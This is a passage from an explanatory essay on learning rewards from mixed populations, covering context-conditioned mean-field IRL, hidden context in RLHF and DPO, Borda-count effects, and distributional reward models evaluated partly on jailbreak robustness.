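Neither of these methods allows for a crowd whose behaviour affects its members' rewards. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*, extend MF-AIRL, the adversarial method for mean field games, to populations with different rewards. Each trajectory has a hidden label m, called its context, and the reward becomes r(s, a, μ, m). The observer has a mixed collection of trajectories without labels. Training repeats the following steps:

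1. An inference network q(m | trajectory) guesses the context of each sampled trajectory.
2. The algorithm estimates a separate mean field for each context, giving each trajectory a weight equal to its probability of belonging there.
3. Simulated agents and a classifier compete, as in MF-AIRL, but both also receive the context.
4. The networks adjust so that the simulated trajectories reveal which context produced them.

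Without the last step, training could settle on one reward that ignores the context altogether. The step rewards the algorithm for making the contexts distinguishable. (The printed formula for the mean fields omits a division by each context's share of the trajectories, so the shares within a context don't add up to one.)

The researchers used the virus, malware and investment games, with two equally common contexts in each. In the virus game, for example, the penalty for keeping one's distance was 0.5 in one context and 1 in the other. The new method's policies were close to the demonstrators', while those from population-level IRL and ordinary MF-AIRL were much further away. This shows that the new method can separate two contexts, but the other methods were bound to do poorly because they had to fit a single reward to both.

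They also applied the method to a month of taxi records from part of Queens in New York, assuming two kinds of driver. The learned policy raised drivers' average profit by 2.3 to 3.4% compared with an earlier model of the same market, but served 0.4 to 0.7% fewer passengers. However, the profit they compared was part of the learned model, so the gain doesn't show that the records contain two kinds of driver or that real drivers would earn more.

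Each context is a separate mean field game, in which people respond only to others in the same context. This suits several cities with different tastes better than one city where different kinds of driver share the streets. In the earlier example with two routes, half the population was selfish and half altruistic, and only the selfish travellers took B, at a cost of 1 each. If the observer treated the selfish travellers as a separate population, they would see all of them on B and conclude that B costs no more than 1 even when everyone uses it, although the true cost would be 2. The observer could avoid this error by sorting people into types but calculating each type's reward from the traffic of all types together.

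### When the groups can be found

The evidence that these methods find the right groups comes mainly from simulations. The canteen example suggests what the methods need to succeed with real data.

Each record has to contain enough choices, and the person's reward has to stay the same throughout. If every record is a single choice in the same situation, the observer again has only one pooled share. Long trajectories help because each step adds another choice, possibly in a different state.

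The groups also have to behave differently where the observer can see them. Two kinds of driver who disagree only about toll roads behave the same in a city without any. Even if everyone is sorted into the right group, the single-agent ambiguities remain, because potential shaping applies to each group's reward separately. And if tastes vary continuously, as they do among Noothigattu and colleagues' teachers, there are no true groups, though a few groups may still be a useful approximation.

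### Comparing a chatbot's answers

Chatbot developers face the canteen's problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, fit a reward function to the choices and train the chatbot to score highly on it. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which is the softmax choice model with two options, and normally fit one reward function for everybody.

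In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's replies but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is replying. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. So the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which saves most users a little time but seriously harms a few.

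They prove that with hidden context the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a person prefers the answer to an alternative. With two answers this is majority rule, so the hot curry wins. The ranking agrees with the average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and if that distribution meets a mild condition. Here the distribution is not the same for every answer, because the minority is averse to one dish.

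No algorithm can solve this problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that even unlimited anonymous comparisons of every pair of answers are not always enough to determine which answer has the higher average reward. The canteen could get round this by offering discounts, because the value of a discount to each person is known, but ordinary comparisons of answers include nothing like that.

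With three or more answers, the Borda count also depends on which ones people happen to compare. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of user:

| Answer | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

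The first and second answers are almost tied when people compare them directly, but the first beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats it only 52% of the time. If the third answer makes up 2% of the alternatives, the second has the higher Borda count, but at 4% the first does. A developer could therefore change what the chatbot learns by adding a few more examples of an answer that nobody likes best. Collecting more data wouldn't remove the effect.

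Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward, produces the same ranking. They also analysed a Pew survey of 5,101 Americans on how likely they were to consider an electric car. After estimating a reward for each political group, they found that the Borda count favoured a middling reply, while the average reward favoured "not at all likely". The survey wasn't about chatbots, but the result suggests that ordinary disagreements are enough to make the two rules give different results.

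### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. Developers can treat a wide distribution as a sign that hidden context may matter. The researchers tested the model on a public data set from Anthropic. People had judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, but the researchers didn't tell the model which instruction applied to each pair. In one version of the model, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness half, 77% after training on the harmlessness half and only 53% after training on both halves.

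They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The cautious model in the table ranks answers by the bottom 1% of their score distributions.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
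| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the caution. Without it, the same distributional model ranked the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time.

Finding disagreement is easier than measuring its strength. If the canteen gave each dish a normal distribution of scores, a 65.8% share would fit any spread, with the hot curry's average score always higher by 0.41 times the standard deviation of the difference. The experiment had only two contexts, which came from the instructions, so it is a simpler test than a crowd of people with different values would be.

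### What developers would need to record

A developer could begin by recording who gave each reply. Shirali and colleagues propose a correction to DPO, which they describe as approximate, for data in which each comparison comes with another by the same person. The canteen example shows why two replies per person aren't enough to find the average reward. A simple correction that estimates the spread of rewards from pairs of visits, and assumes the spread is small, would change the fitted reward from 0.65 to about 0.87. This is further from the true average of −0.1, because pairs of visits don't show that the disagreement is lopsided.

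Shirali and colleagues also consider an ideal case in which someone of every type judges every pair. They find a training objective for DPO-style methods that leads to the policy with the highest average reward, given enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. To see how unanimous votes can reveal an average, imagine canteen panels of nine people from the majority and one from the minority. In a softmax model, the probability of a unanimous vote for hot, divided by that of a unanimous vote for mild, is

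exp(9 × 1 − 10) = e⁻¹.

The exponent is the panel's total reward, and dividing it by ten gives the correct average of −0.1. But only about one panel in 100,000 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that no objective of this kind can both lead to the right policy and learn from the disagreements. They propose instead fitting a separate reward for each type or person and then averaging the rewards, which requires more computation and storage.

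Some data sets now have records long enough to try this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one in which the median participant made 67 comparisons, with instructions to rely only on their own opinions. The answers differ from one comparison to the next, so an analyst still has to assume something about how a person's preferences in one conversation relate to her preferences in another.

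### Combining what people want

What each customer wants is a factual question, even if the data can't fully answer it, but deciding which curry to serve is partly an ethical question. Canteen staff who knew everyone's choice probabilities exactly would still have to decide how to weigh a small benefit to many people against a large loss to a few.

The average reward already contains a judgement about this, because it compares strengths of preference between people. Choices reveal only the ratio of a person's reward to her temperature. The minority would behave exactly the same if the hot curry were worse for them by only 1 but their temperature were 0.1, meaning that they chose more consistently for a given difference in reward. The average would then favour the hot curry by 0.8. The choice to set τ = 1 for everybody therefore determines which dish has the higher average reward in this example.

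Shirali and colleagues argue for the average because most other rules depend on information that choices don't reveal. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards doesn't change what she chooses, so a sensible rule shouldn't depend on such constants. Suppose the canteen wants to help whoever is worst off. If the mild curry is worth 0 to everyone and the hot one is worth −10 to the minority, the canteen serves the mild one. If we add 20 to both of the minority's rewards, the majority become the worst off under either dish, and the canteen serves the hot one. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem, and the average gives everyone equal weight.

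This is a good reason not to apply the worst-off rule to choice data alone, but it isn't a reason to think the rule is wrong. Someone who knew that the hot curry made the minority ill could compare the minority's situation with the majority's without having to infer either from sales.

The Borda count isn't necessarily wrong either. It limits the influence of strong preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But it is a voting rule under which people can gain by misreporting their preferences. Developers who fit a single reward to pooled comparisons currently adopt it by default, though a developer might choose it deliberately.

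Noothigattu and colleagues avoid the problem of weighing people against one another by treating their differences as errors. They draw on John Rawls's suggestion that people share a set of moral rules but apply them imperfectly, much as speakers make grammatical mistakes. If that is right, there is a common reward to discover. But the minority's stomach ache is not a mistake in applying a shared rule. Noothigattu and colleagues also caution that learning from people whose values don't centre on a reasonable moral system could lead to bad behaviour.

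Often the best solution is to serve both curries. A chatbot can likewise give different answers to different people if it knows enough about them. Shirali and colleagues note that developers may still want a single policy when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences, or when they can't tell a user's type.
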